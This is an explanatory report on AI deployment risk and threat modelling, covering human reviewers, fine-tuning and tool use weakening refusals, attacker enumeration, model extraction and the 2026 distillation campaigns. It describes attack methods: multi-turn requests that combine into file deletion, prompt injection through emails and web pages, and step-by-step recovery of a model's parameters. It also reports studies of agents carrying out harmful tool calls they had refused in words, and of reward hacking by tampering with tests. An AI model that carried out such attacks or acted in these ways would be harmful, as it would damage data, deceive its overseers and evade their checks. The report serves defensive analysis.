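The harm from a wrong sepsis score depends on what the staff do with it. If the score prompts a nurse to look at the patient again, the nurse can correct many of the errors. If the hospital uses the same score to decide who gets an intensive care bed, there may be nobody to correct them. When a reviewer stops 90% of failures before they do harm, removing that reviewer increases expected harm tenfold.

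Keeping a reviewer doesn't guarantee this protection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes automation bias, in which clinicians defer to an algorithm even when their own judgement would have been correct. A reviewer may also catch fewer errors in a new use, for example because there are more outputs to check or because most alerts are false.

Part of the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department concerns this kind of authority. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, Anthropic was willing to let its model Claude help the US fight wars, but not carry out mass surveillance of Americans or kill without human involvement. The department demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose and labeled the company a security risk.

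A person who must approve each strike can stop some of the model's errors, so removing that person raises expected harm even if the model's error rate stays the same. Mass surveillance can do harm even when the model makes no errors, and a more accurate model could make that harm worse. The Pentagon's standard of lawful use doesn't settle either issue, because a use can be legal even if no one has assessed the system for it. Whoever decides on a new use needs that assessment, even though one could reasonably argue that the decision belongs to the Pentagon because an elected government should decide how its forces operate and a supplier knows too little about an operation to judge it.

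The courts have so far ruled on how the government treated Anthropic, and as reported, neither ruling depended on whether Claude is reliable enough for the uses in dispute. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). That ruling left the military free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the label and upheld it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Associated Press had earlier described the Washington case as separate and narrower (*Judge*, 2026).

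### Attackers with new motives

The rate of accidental failures depends on how often each kind of input occurs in ordinary use, but attackers choose their inputs. In the worked example, the system fails on 20% of rare inputs, and an attacker can choose to send nothing else. If the attempts are independent, ten of them have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of causing at least one failure. The average failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a system that someone has a reason to attack.

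A new use can give people a reason to attack a system. For example, once a company connects a chatbot to its files and databases, an outsider can try to use it to reach data that they cannot open directly. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who spread a harmful request over several turns. In one example, the user asks for a small function that returns a delete command, then for another that returns the location of the entire file system, and finally asks the agent to run the two together.

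Each request looks harmless by itself, and without tools the model could only produce text. With tools but no added defence, three fairly small models completed between 48% and 66% of the harmful tasks in the study's main test. A team that had assessed one of these models only as a chatbot would have had no reason to consider that it might delete files.

### Safeguards after fine-tuning and integration

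A deployer may rely on a model's training to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new training data is harmless. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three audio models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. After fine-tuning on harmless recordings, jailbreak success rates rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers had selected these recordings with a proximity filter, so an ordinary collection might do less damage. The fine-tuned models could still detect harmful requests internally but refused fewer of them.

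*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from fine-tuning models for medicine. Safety got worse in three model families, improved consistently in one and varied with model size in another. The improvement suggests that a team can specialise a model without losing its safeguards, but a hospital can't assume that a medical model is safer than the general model it came from.

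Connecting a model to tools can also make its safeguards less effective, even without further training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers to questions about a situation are a poor guide to how an agent built on that model would behave in it. A test question might state in a few lines that the model is about to be replaced and ask whether it would copy itself. An agent in that situation would have to infer the same facts from emails, chat messages and files, and it could act on them. The paper describes its evidence against generalising from answers to actions as preliminary.

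A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still act on it when it has tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that refuse a request in words and carry out the forbidden action anyway. It cites an earlier study in which a browser agent based on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours when people reworded the prompts, although the model had refused the same requests in chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, found that models with tools acted on up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. The internal signal behind refusals was weaker during tool use in four of the five models. Restoring it reversed only a minority of unsafe calls in four of the five, so suppressed refusals explain only part of the problem.

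*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) examined cases in which open-weight models (models anyone can download) called a tool in response to a harmful request. In 33.6% of these calls, the model also wrote a genuine refusal in the same turn. A company that monitors only the text of conversations would miss the tool calls and count these refusals as successes for its safeguards.

### How far safety training transfers

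Some safety training does carry over to new conditions. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks where breaking a stated rule earned more reward than following it. For example, the model could get more work done by exceeding its authorised number of calls to an outside service. One version learned from task reward alone, while another lost reward whenever it broke a rule.

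Shen then tested both versions on 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the rules about evidence and approval changed partway through. The version trained with the penalty completed the work without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the other. It also broke fewer rules when a limit applied to each account separately, a kind of limit absent from its training. It made more calls when the instructions allowed them, so it had not simply learned to do less.

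The penalty helped less when the kind of violation changed. After training only on software repair, where a model can raise its score by tampering with the acceptance test, the version with the penalty still broke the rules in 27.4% of attempts at allocating resources, compared with 45.2% for the version without it.

Comparing against reward-only training also makes the penalty look more effective, because reward-only training makes models worse at following rules. On one set of tasks with restricted permissions, the original model completed 72.9% safely, the reward-only version 25.0% and the penalised version 91.7%. Most of the gap between the two trained versions was damage from reward-only training that the penalty prevented. Shen has not tested whether the results hold for larger models.

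Dai and colleagues found a similar limit with an add-on module that reads the conversation and steers a model before each action. They trained it on 55 tasks involving files and tested it in eight other settings, including databases and online shops. The module cut the success rate of attacks spread over several turns from 41–63%, depending on the model, to 0–6.8%. It caused no unnecessary refusals on 50 harmless tasks. It helped much less against prompt injection, where the success rate for one model fell from 20.7% to 13.1%.

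Training on written refusals can also affect tool use. In a pilot experiment, *Before Retrieval Begins* fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests paired with refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary responses. The training data contained no tool calls. Some models then made fewer harmful tool calls and otherwise behaved normally. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of tool use on harmless requests dropped to 80.7%. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might give different results.

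In these experiments, safety training transferred well to new tools and permissions when the attack or violation stayed similar, but only partly when it changed. A deployer can reasonably expect such training to lower the probability of failure in a related use, but should measure that probability with the real tools connected. The deployer must also estimate how often each kind of input will occur and how much harm a failure would do, because these depend on the new use and not on the model's training.

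## Listing attackers and what they can do

A company that connects its chatbot to files and databases has new attackers to consider. Analysts can find most of them systematically by listing, in order, the assets, the interfaces, the people who can reach each interface, and what each person could do there.

### From assets to capabilities

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid developed a detailed version of this procedure at Intel, described in *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025). They look for assets at every stage of an AI system's life, from collecting data to running the finished model. Some assets are valuable in themselves, such as a file of customers' personal data, while others protect something else, such as the key that decrypts that file. Test results are also assets, because they show an attacker where a model is weak. For the assistant that answers employees' questions from company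 files and the web, the list would include the salary files, the accuracy of the price list and the assistant's permission to edit files.

An interface is any point where data, instructions or components enter or leave the system. The chat window is the obvious one, but the assistant also reads web pages and files that other people wrote. It receives model updates from a supplier, uses software libraries from public repositories and writes logs. If employees can rate its answers and the company retrains the model on those ratings, the rating button is an interface too.

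For each interface, the analysts list everyone who can reach it, whether or not they seem to have a motive. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that strengthen one another, distinguishes eight roles: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider and client. Most people in these roles never need to log in as a user. Anyone who can publish a web page can reach the assistant through its web search.

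The last list records what each person could do at each interface. Reading a file, changing it and adding to it are separate capabilities, so "has access" is too vague. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out a capability particular to AI: adding examples to a training set without being able to read or change the rest. A team that asks who can read or change its training data might correctly answer "only our engineers" and overlook everyone who can add to it by pressing the rating button.

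Known attacks often need several capabilities at once. In one of the Intel researchers' examples, an attacker uses a backdoor attack to get banned adverts past a filter. The attacker adds a faint pattern to some training images labelled "harmless", so that the model learns to associate the pattern with harmless adverts, and later puts the same pattern on a banned advert. This requires the ability to add training data and to submit an advert. The attack is in scope if the analysts' list contains both capabilities. Otherwise, the analysts record which is missing and why.

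People writing a threat model can't list the interfaces inside a supplier's business, so for each outside component they write down what someone might have done to it before it arrived. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues allow them to assume less interference if the component's origin is well documented, if its producer has a good reputation, or if many people use and study it. Popularity is arguably the weakest of these reasons, because a popular component is also a more rewarding target.

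### Starting from assets, attacks or the diagram

Many analysts instead start from an attack in a catalogue such as ATLAS and check whether each of its steps could happen in their product. This suits people with little experience of AI security, because somebody else has already worked out the attack. But according to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, analysts then have to re-examine the whole product for each new attack, including suppliers' systems that they cannot inspect. Analysts who start from assets examine the product once and compare every new attack with the same list of capabilities.

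That argument is plausible, but the Intel researchers illustrate their method with a single question-answering system and do not measure how many threats it finds. The method also depends on a complete list of assets. In the deepfake example, a team that listed only its own company's property would have left out the interests of the people in the forged videos.

A data flow diagram is probably the best place to look for interfaces, because every arrow across a trust boundary is one, and a reviewer can see whether the team has considered it. But a team can easily leave out suppliers' updates and logs. A diagram can also produce an unmanageable number of entries. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen studied student teams whose diagrams averaged 14 elements. An exhaustive analysis would have produced an average of 214 threats per diagram.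 At the students' pace, one analyst would have needed up to 26 working days for the largest diagram.

The approaches work well together. Analysts can take the interfaces from the diagram, use the assets to decide which interfaces to examine first, and consult the catalogue last, as a check. If they start with the catalogue, they may stop looking once they reach the end of it.

### How much analysts miss

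Scandariato and colleagues mainly examined how many threats people overlook when using STRIDE. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science worked in 14 teams on a digital publishing system for newspapers. They attended three lectures and had a catalogue that divides each STRIDE category into specific threats. Security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied and then marked the teams' reports.

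In the first two years, on average, 19% of the threats that teams reported were wrong, and teams missed 64% of the threats that applied. In the third year, when the system already had login and permission controls, the figures were 24% and 69%. The best team found 53 of 55 applicable threats, and the worst found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more time did not find more threats, and the students did not seem to realise how much they had missed.

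Experienced analysts might do better, and the study covered only one system. The experts also counted a type of threat as overlooked if a team gave no example of it, so the figures depend on how finely the catalogue divides threats. The test was lenient in one respect, though, because the students had the catalogue in front of them and a threat missing from it could not count against them.

In the two categories with the most omissions, information disclosure and denial of service, the researchers saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. The students seemed overwhelmed by the number of possibilities. This suggests that separate lists would partly fill each other's gaps, and a team can use the overlap to estimate what it has missed. If two analysts working alone find n₁ and n₂ valid threats, with m in common, a rough estimate of the total is

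$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two analysts list 20 and 24 threats, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 60. The two lists together contain 36 different threats, so about 24 are probably missing. The true number is likely to be higher, because both analysts tend to find the easy threats, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The estimate also excludes threats that neither analyst could have found, such as those behind an interface missing from the diagram they both used.

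Methods designed for AI do not solve the problem either. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three of them to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports with the help of language models. It compared the results with OWASP's ten risk categories for language model applications, nine of which were relevant.

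All three methods found disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning of data or models, and attempts to exhaust the system's resources. They missed supply-chain flaws (weaknesses in models, data or code from outside), excessive agency, system prompt leakage (exposure of the developer's standing instructions to the model), unsafe handling of the model's output, and misinformation. The AI-as-a-Service framework, which uses STRIDE, also missed prompt injection. That is a serious omission for this system because anyone who can email the company may be able to get text into the model's input.

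The study is good evidence that such methods can miss whole categories of threat, but it can't show how often they do. It covers a single case, and the researchers had to judge which OWASP category each threat belonged to. They examined only the AI-assisted processes and the data flowing in and out of them, which may have made supply-chain flaws harder to find. The comparison also didn't count threats that a method found outside OWASP's ten categories.

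The methods were still useful to the company. Seven of its developers read the results. One, commenting on data leaking through cloud services, said, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own".

### Why the lists are too short

Catalogues miss attacks partly because they describe the systems their authors knew. The attacks that the AI-as-a-Service framework adds to STRIDE come mostly from machine learning research done before language models were common, which probably explains why the framework omits prompt injection. All three methods in the study date from 2024, and companies now give models many more tools and permissions.

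Analysts may also treat a model as an ordinary software component and ask who can change its code. But a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so someone can alter it without touching the code. A model's output also needs more suspicion than an ordinary program's, because it may be wrong or reflect a stranger's instructions. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues therefore want threat models to show where a flawed output could end up and who is responsible for checking it. This would help with excessive agency and unsafe output handling, which both depend on what happens after the model answers.

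Researchers often make the opposite mistake and study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system, as Appel (2025) notes in the literature review *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*. A team that relies on their work may understand attacks on the model well but overlook the database next to it.

Few people know both machine learning and security. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security, and only 17.3% of both and of attacks on machine learning. The survey targeted machine learning practitioners, so it shows little about what security staff know. Appel cites a study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of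 none of the common attacks the researchers mentioned.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a security background were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning. It found no such link for a machine learning background, but it surveyed only 12 people, and one of the two tests narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The finding about security staff fits the larger surveys, but the small sample could easily explain why no link appeared for machine learning staff.

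A shared list of capabilities can help hardware and AI experts work together. In an example from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, a hardware expert finds that an attacker could briefly change a model's parameters while it is running. The hardware expert can list this capability without knowing how it would affect the model's answers, and an AI expert can then work out the effect without understanding the hardware fault.

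### Attackers who help each other

A list that includes every attacker can still underestimate them if it considers each one alone. Duddu and colleagues note that earlier surveys of attacks on machine learning mostly treated risks in isolation. They collected 40 papers in which one attack makes another more effective. In 28 of these, someone interferes with training, which helps whoever later attacks the finished model. In the other 12, both attacks target the finished model.

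Attackers can have a financial reason to cooperate. Someone searching for an input that fools a model may query it many times and throw away most of the answers. Another attacker who wants to copy the model could buy those answers or share the cost of collecting them. A per-customer query limit would not prevent this, because neither attacker has to exceed it.

Duddu and colleagues predicted which further combinations would work by looking for attacks that produce something another attack needs. They then tested five of these combinations. In one test, the attacker tried to find out whether men made up 45% or 55% of the faces in a model's training data, after practicing on stand-in models. The attack was right 70% of the time on average with stand-ins trained independently, and 98% to 99% of the time with stand-ins copied from the target model.

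Some attacks interfere with each other. As the researchers predicted, poisoning the training data made a model harder to copy. On one set of images, copies of a clean model agreed with the original 67% of the time, compared with 40% for copies of a poisoned model.

These experiments show that attacks can be combined, but not how often real attackers cooperate. Duddu and colleagues suggest that they might, citing other crimes such as the sale of stolen data to identity thieves. The tests also covered only a few combinations on standard image datasets. Still, the idea is easy to apply to a list of attackers. Six attackers form only 15 pairs, and analysts can ask what each attacker in a pair has that the other lacks.

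A contractor may know the name of a salary file but have no permission to open it. A stranger can plant an instruction for the assistant on a web page but doesn't know which file to ask for. Together, they could plant an instruction that names the file. Analysts who considered them separately might rate both as harmless.

### Attackers with more access than most systems give

A list can also include unrealistic attackers. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared the access their systems give outsiders with the access that published attacks require. All six attacks it studied were possible against some of the systems, but researchers often assumed more access than attackers would have.

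About a third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders send inputs and see the outputs, while 25.1% gave them no access to inputs, outputs, training data or the model. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box attack with crafted inputs, while 34.6% gave the access needed for one that doesn't require the model's parameters. In an earlier review, 13 of 16 papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. The researchers estimated that fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. Many attacks also assumed more queries than most systems allow.

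This criticism matters because a team has limited time. If it spends a month defending against someone who can rewrite a fifth of its training data, when nobody can, it has a month less to defend against attacks through the emails its model reads every day.

The same survey shows how a team can rule out an attacker too quickly. Most respondents (71.6%) said outsiders had no access to their training data. Yet about 42% of them took at least some of that data from public sources, where a stranger might have altered it before collection. Almost half of all respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, which gives the supplier, or anyone who has tampered with the supplier's model, a way to compromise the fine-tuned model.

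Respondents could report only the access they knew about, so Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater. They ran the survey in 2023 and did not send it to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The survey therefore covers few companies that build products on someone else's language model, and these products often have a chat window open to any customer. The percentages may be out of date, but the advice to check what access a system really gives still applies.

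### Reasons for including and excluding an attacker

Each entry on the list should name an interface, a person who can reach it and what that person could do there. For example, "any customer can add training examples by rating answers" is specific enough for a colleague to check and suggests where to put a defence, while "an attacker poisons the training data" is too vague. Once analysts know that an attack is possible, they can decide separately how much time and money to assume the attacker would spend.

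Leaving an attacker off the list needs a reason too. That reason belongs in the assumption register and has to hold for every interface. For example, a login page stops a stranger from using the chat window, but not from publishing a web page that the assistant reads.

Leaving an attacker off the list arguably needs more care than adding one, because a reviewer can spot an unrealistic attacker and remove it, but nothing on the list shows that one is missing. The table lists some capabilities that are easy to omit, with questions that can reveal them.

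| Capability | Interface that grants it | Question that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting enough outputs to copy the model | Customer accounts, free trials and partners' products | How many answers could several customers collect between them before we noticed? |
| Giving the model instructions without having an account | Web pages, emails, attachments and shared files | Who can write anything that the model reads? |
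| Adding training data without seeing the rest | Rating buttons, stored conversations and public datasets | Which of our training examples could a stranger have written? |
| Changing a component before it arrives | Downloaded models, software libraries and updates | Who could have altered this before we received it, and how would we know? |
| Using the system's permissions | Tools that send messages, edit files or spend money | What is the worst thing the model could do with this tool if it obeyed a stranger? |
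| Reading the developer's instructions to the model | Answers, error messages and logs | What could a user do after reading the whole system prompt? |
| Sending harmful content to another program | Any software that runs or displays the model's output | What acts on this output before a person has checked it? |
| Learning where the model is weak | Test reports, monitoring dashboards and confidence scores | Who outside the team can see which inputs the model gets wrong? |
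| Combining two people's access | Any two interfaces on the list | What could these two people do together that neither could do alone? |

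## Model extraction: copying a system through its outputs

A customer learns something about how an AI service behaves from each answer it gives. With enough answers, the customer can build a system that behaves in much the same way, without breaking into anything. Query access is therefore an attacker capability, and many commercial services grant it to anyone who opens an account.

### Recovering parameters and reproducing behaviour

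An attacker can try to recover a model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Recovering all of them would give the attacker the model itself. Alternatively, the attacker can collect many of the model's inputs and outputs and train a separate model, called a substitute, to respond the same way. The substitute can differ from the original in size and design, and its parameters may be completely different.

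*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of extraction research, describes two common measures of how good a substitute model is. Accuracy is how often the substitute gets the right answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. If the original and the substitute each classify 90 of 100 test images correctly, they have the same accuracy, but if their errors fall on different images, they agree on only 80.

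A competitor who wants to sell the copy cares mostly about its accuracy. Fidelity matters more to someone who wants to predict what the original will do, for example to find inputs that mislead it.

### Exact recovery of a small model

Some models are simple enough for an attacker to recover exactly with a few queries. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability p. With d features, the relationship is

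$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

The attacker chooses the features x and sees the confidence score p, so only the d weights and the constant b are unknown. Each query that returns an exact score gives one linear equation in these unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries give enough equations to solve for them.

A spam filter might have two features, the number of links in an email (x₁) and the number of attachments (x₂). An attacker sends it three emails.

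| Email | Score | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| No links, no attachments | 0.20 | b = ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.386 |
| One link, no attachments | 0.50 | w₁ + b = ln(0.50/0.50) = 0 |
| No links, one attachment | 0.80 | w₂ + b = ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386 |

The solution is b = −1.386, w₁ = 1.386 and w₂ = 2.773. The attacker can now calculate the filter's score for any email without sending it. An email with one link and one attachment has a total of 2.773, which corresponds to a spam probability of 94%.

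The queries are "suitable" only if each one adds new information. Three emails with zero, one and two links but no attachments would reveal nothing about w₂. The attacker must also know which features the filter uses and be able to set them freely. Under those conditions, the attacker needs only 101 queries to copy a model with 100 features, which a free trial might well allow.

Less precise scores make the parameters harder to recover. If the filter rounded scores to the nearest 10%, the same three answers would only narrow w₂ to between about 2.2 and 3.5, and the attacker would need more queries to narrow it further. If the filter returned only "spam" or "not spam", the attacker could never recover the parameters exactly, because doubling all three changes the scores but not the labels. An attacker doesn't need the exact parameters to copy how the filter sorts email, so hiding the scores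 protects the parameters better than the behaviour.

### One layer of a commercial language model

Researchers have also recovered the exact parameters of some small neural networks. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain why these methods don't work on commercial language models. Those models are far larger, contain components the methods can't handle and return scores of limited precision. They also take text as input, while the methods need numbers that can be finely adjusted. Carlini and colleagues instead attacked the last layer, where the mathematics is simple.

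Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It gets these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden vector g, by a matrix W:

$$s = Wg$$

In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, the hidden vector has 4,096 numbers and the list of scores has 32,000. The matrix that converts the vector into scores can't add information, so the model can produce only some of the possible lists of scores.

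A toy model with a four-token vocabulary and a hidden vector of two numbers shows the effect. The attacker sees only the scores.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" | "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The scores for prompt C are exactly twice those for A plus those for B. Every further prompt the attacker sends will also produce a list of scores that is some combination of A's and B's. The collection's rank, which is the largest number of lists in it that are not combinations of one another, is therefore two, and the attacker concludes that the hidden vector has two numbers.

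Real scores contain rounding errors, so no list is ever an exact combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much each further dimension contributes to the data and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop became visible once they had collected slightly more than 2,048 lists. Their estimate of the hidden size was within one of the true value for five of the six open models they tested. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

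An attacker can recover the matrix W from the same data, except for an ambiguity that outputs alone cannot resolve. Swapping the two hidden numbers in the toy model along with the two columns of W leaves every score the same, so the attacker can't tell which version the owner has.

Commercial services did not return complete lists of token scores, but several returned the top few and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens to steer the output. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the complete lists by using these two features together over many queries. Analysts can miss this capability when they review the parts of an interface separately, because each feature looks harmless by itself.

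For under $20, the researchers extracted the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and confirmed hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo cost under $200, and they estimated that extracting its whole matrix would cost under $2,000 in queries. They had OpenAI's approval and later deleted the data. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

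The result is now historical, and it was limited even at the time. In LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter version, a matrix of 32,000 by 4,096 holds about 131 million parameters, or roughly 2% of the model. But OpenAI had kept these models' parameters secret, and the attack recovered some of them for less than the price of a textbook, using features available to any paying customer.

### Copying by distillation

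An attacker who wants a language model's capabilities has little need for its parameters, because they can train another model on its outputs. This technique, called distillation, is a standard way to make a small model perform more like a large one, and AI companies routinely apply it to their own models. The developer writes a large set of prompts, collects the stronger model's responses and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones.

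Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a company distilling its own model usually has access to the model's inner workings and original training data. An outsider can still use distillation methods that need only a finished model's responses.

The stronger model can also supply grades and reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that had its model Claude grade other responses against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well as a model practises tasks. Other prompts had Claude write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which gives a weaker model a method to imitate as well as a result.

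OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses the term "adversarial distillation" for systematically training a model on another model's outputs without authorisation. Authorised distillation uses the same training method, so a provider can't recognise the adversarial kind from a single request. Anthropic's approximate example of a prompt it saw repeatedly asks for expert data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning, which many honest customers also want.

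### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, as Uren reported in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop has figures for that campaign.

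On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), in which they accuse the same four companies and two more, StepFun and Z.AI. OpenAI's post, published on 30 September, concerns "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of working through a task, which OpenAI withholds from customers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) gives the figures.

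| Source | Accused | Period | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| | Moonshot AI | Not stated | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million exchanges |
| | All three together | Not stated | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts |
| Anthropic, June, in CyberScoop and Uren | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million exchanges, 25,000 accounts |
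| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Six companies | Since at least late 2024 | Billions of tokens, millions of exchanges |
| OpenAI, September, in CyberScoop | Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" | 1 to 28 July 2026 | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July; 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July |

Although these totals are enormous, usage per account was modest. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each. Those in the Alibaba case averaged about 1,150 over 45 days, or about 26 a day, which is what a busy office worker might send. In the OpenAI case, users averaged four prompts each over the two days.

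The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much ability passed from one model to another. If the 3.4 million exchanges in Moonshot's case averaged 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion tokens, while developers train large models on trillions. Distillation on that scale can't have supplied most of what a model knows. It may still matter a great deal late in training, when a fairly small set of good examples can change how a model reasons or uses tools. The agencies' claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy is stronger than these volumes support.

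### The replies and the doubts about attribution

The day after the advisory, China's foreign ministry told the US to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength (ABC News, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to that report. Later in September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

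Moonshot had already responded to speculation that Kimi K3, the model it released in July, was a distilled copy. Huang Zhenxin, head of its enterprise business, denied this on 21 July and credited original work on K3's architecture (李, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, 2026). The same report describes a post by Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3's release but conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

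Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, then accused Moonshot of drawing on Anthropic's model Fable to develop K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have set a world record by building a frontier model in 15 days. 华尔街见闻 reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia's timeline is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 from Fable's outputs, but a weaker one against it having used some of those outputs in a last round of training, which could take only days.

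Shen (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post article *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence for the claims about K3, and that some highlighted the model's technical innovations.

Anthropic has described more of the evidence for its attributions than OpenAI has. It lists IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says that the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's product plans. Outsiders can't check these claims because Anthropic has not published the underlying data. OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence for its attribution, as CyberScoop notes, and the company declined to add more "for security reasons".

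Some of the advisory's dates don't fit together. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have had later DeepSeek models in mind, and a mistake in one list doesn't make the whole accusation false, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details.

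Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Anthropic's post argues for export controls on chips, and the accused companies want customers to believe that their models are their own work. Linking accounts to a company is easier than showing that the company trained a particular model on the outputs it collected. On the public evidence, large-scale collection of outputs seems very likely. It seems plausible that the named companies were involved, though the evidence is better in some cases than in others, and how much the outputs contributed to any one model is unknown.

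A threat model can leave the last two questions unanswered. It needs to account for the fact that someone with many accounts can collect tens of millions of responses, regardless of who did it.

### What a threat model loses by omitting extraction

The most obvious loss is secrecy. Suppose a manufacturer fine-tunes a support chatbot on ten years of its technicians' notes. It keeps the notes private, but a competitor with a customer account can ask thousands of ordinary repair questions and train a model on the answers. Oliynyk and colleagues note that the law currently protects machine learning models as trade secrets, so an owner whose model leaks can't get that protection back. The owner could perhaps still sue the customer for breaking the terms of service, if it can identify the customer.

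Safeguards may not carry over to the copy either. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the original's protections, such as refusals to help with biological weapons. It cites no test, and the claim helps its case for tighter controls, but the claim is plausible because whoever makes the copy chooses the prompts. If the prompts are all harmless requests for code or analysis, the responses will contain few refusals for the new model to learn from. The study of audio models described earlier also found that even harmless training data can weaken refusals a model already has.

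A copier could avoid this result by including harmful requests in its prompts, so that the new model learns to refuse them, or by adding safeguards of its own. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude for censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from such topics. If so, the company was adding restrictions of its own choosing.

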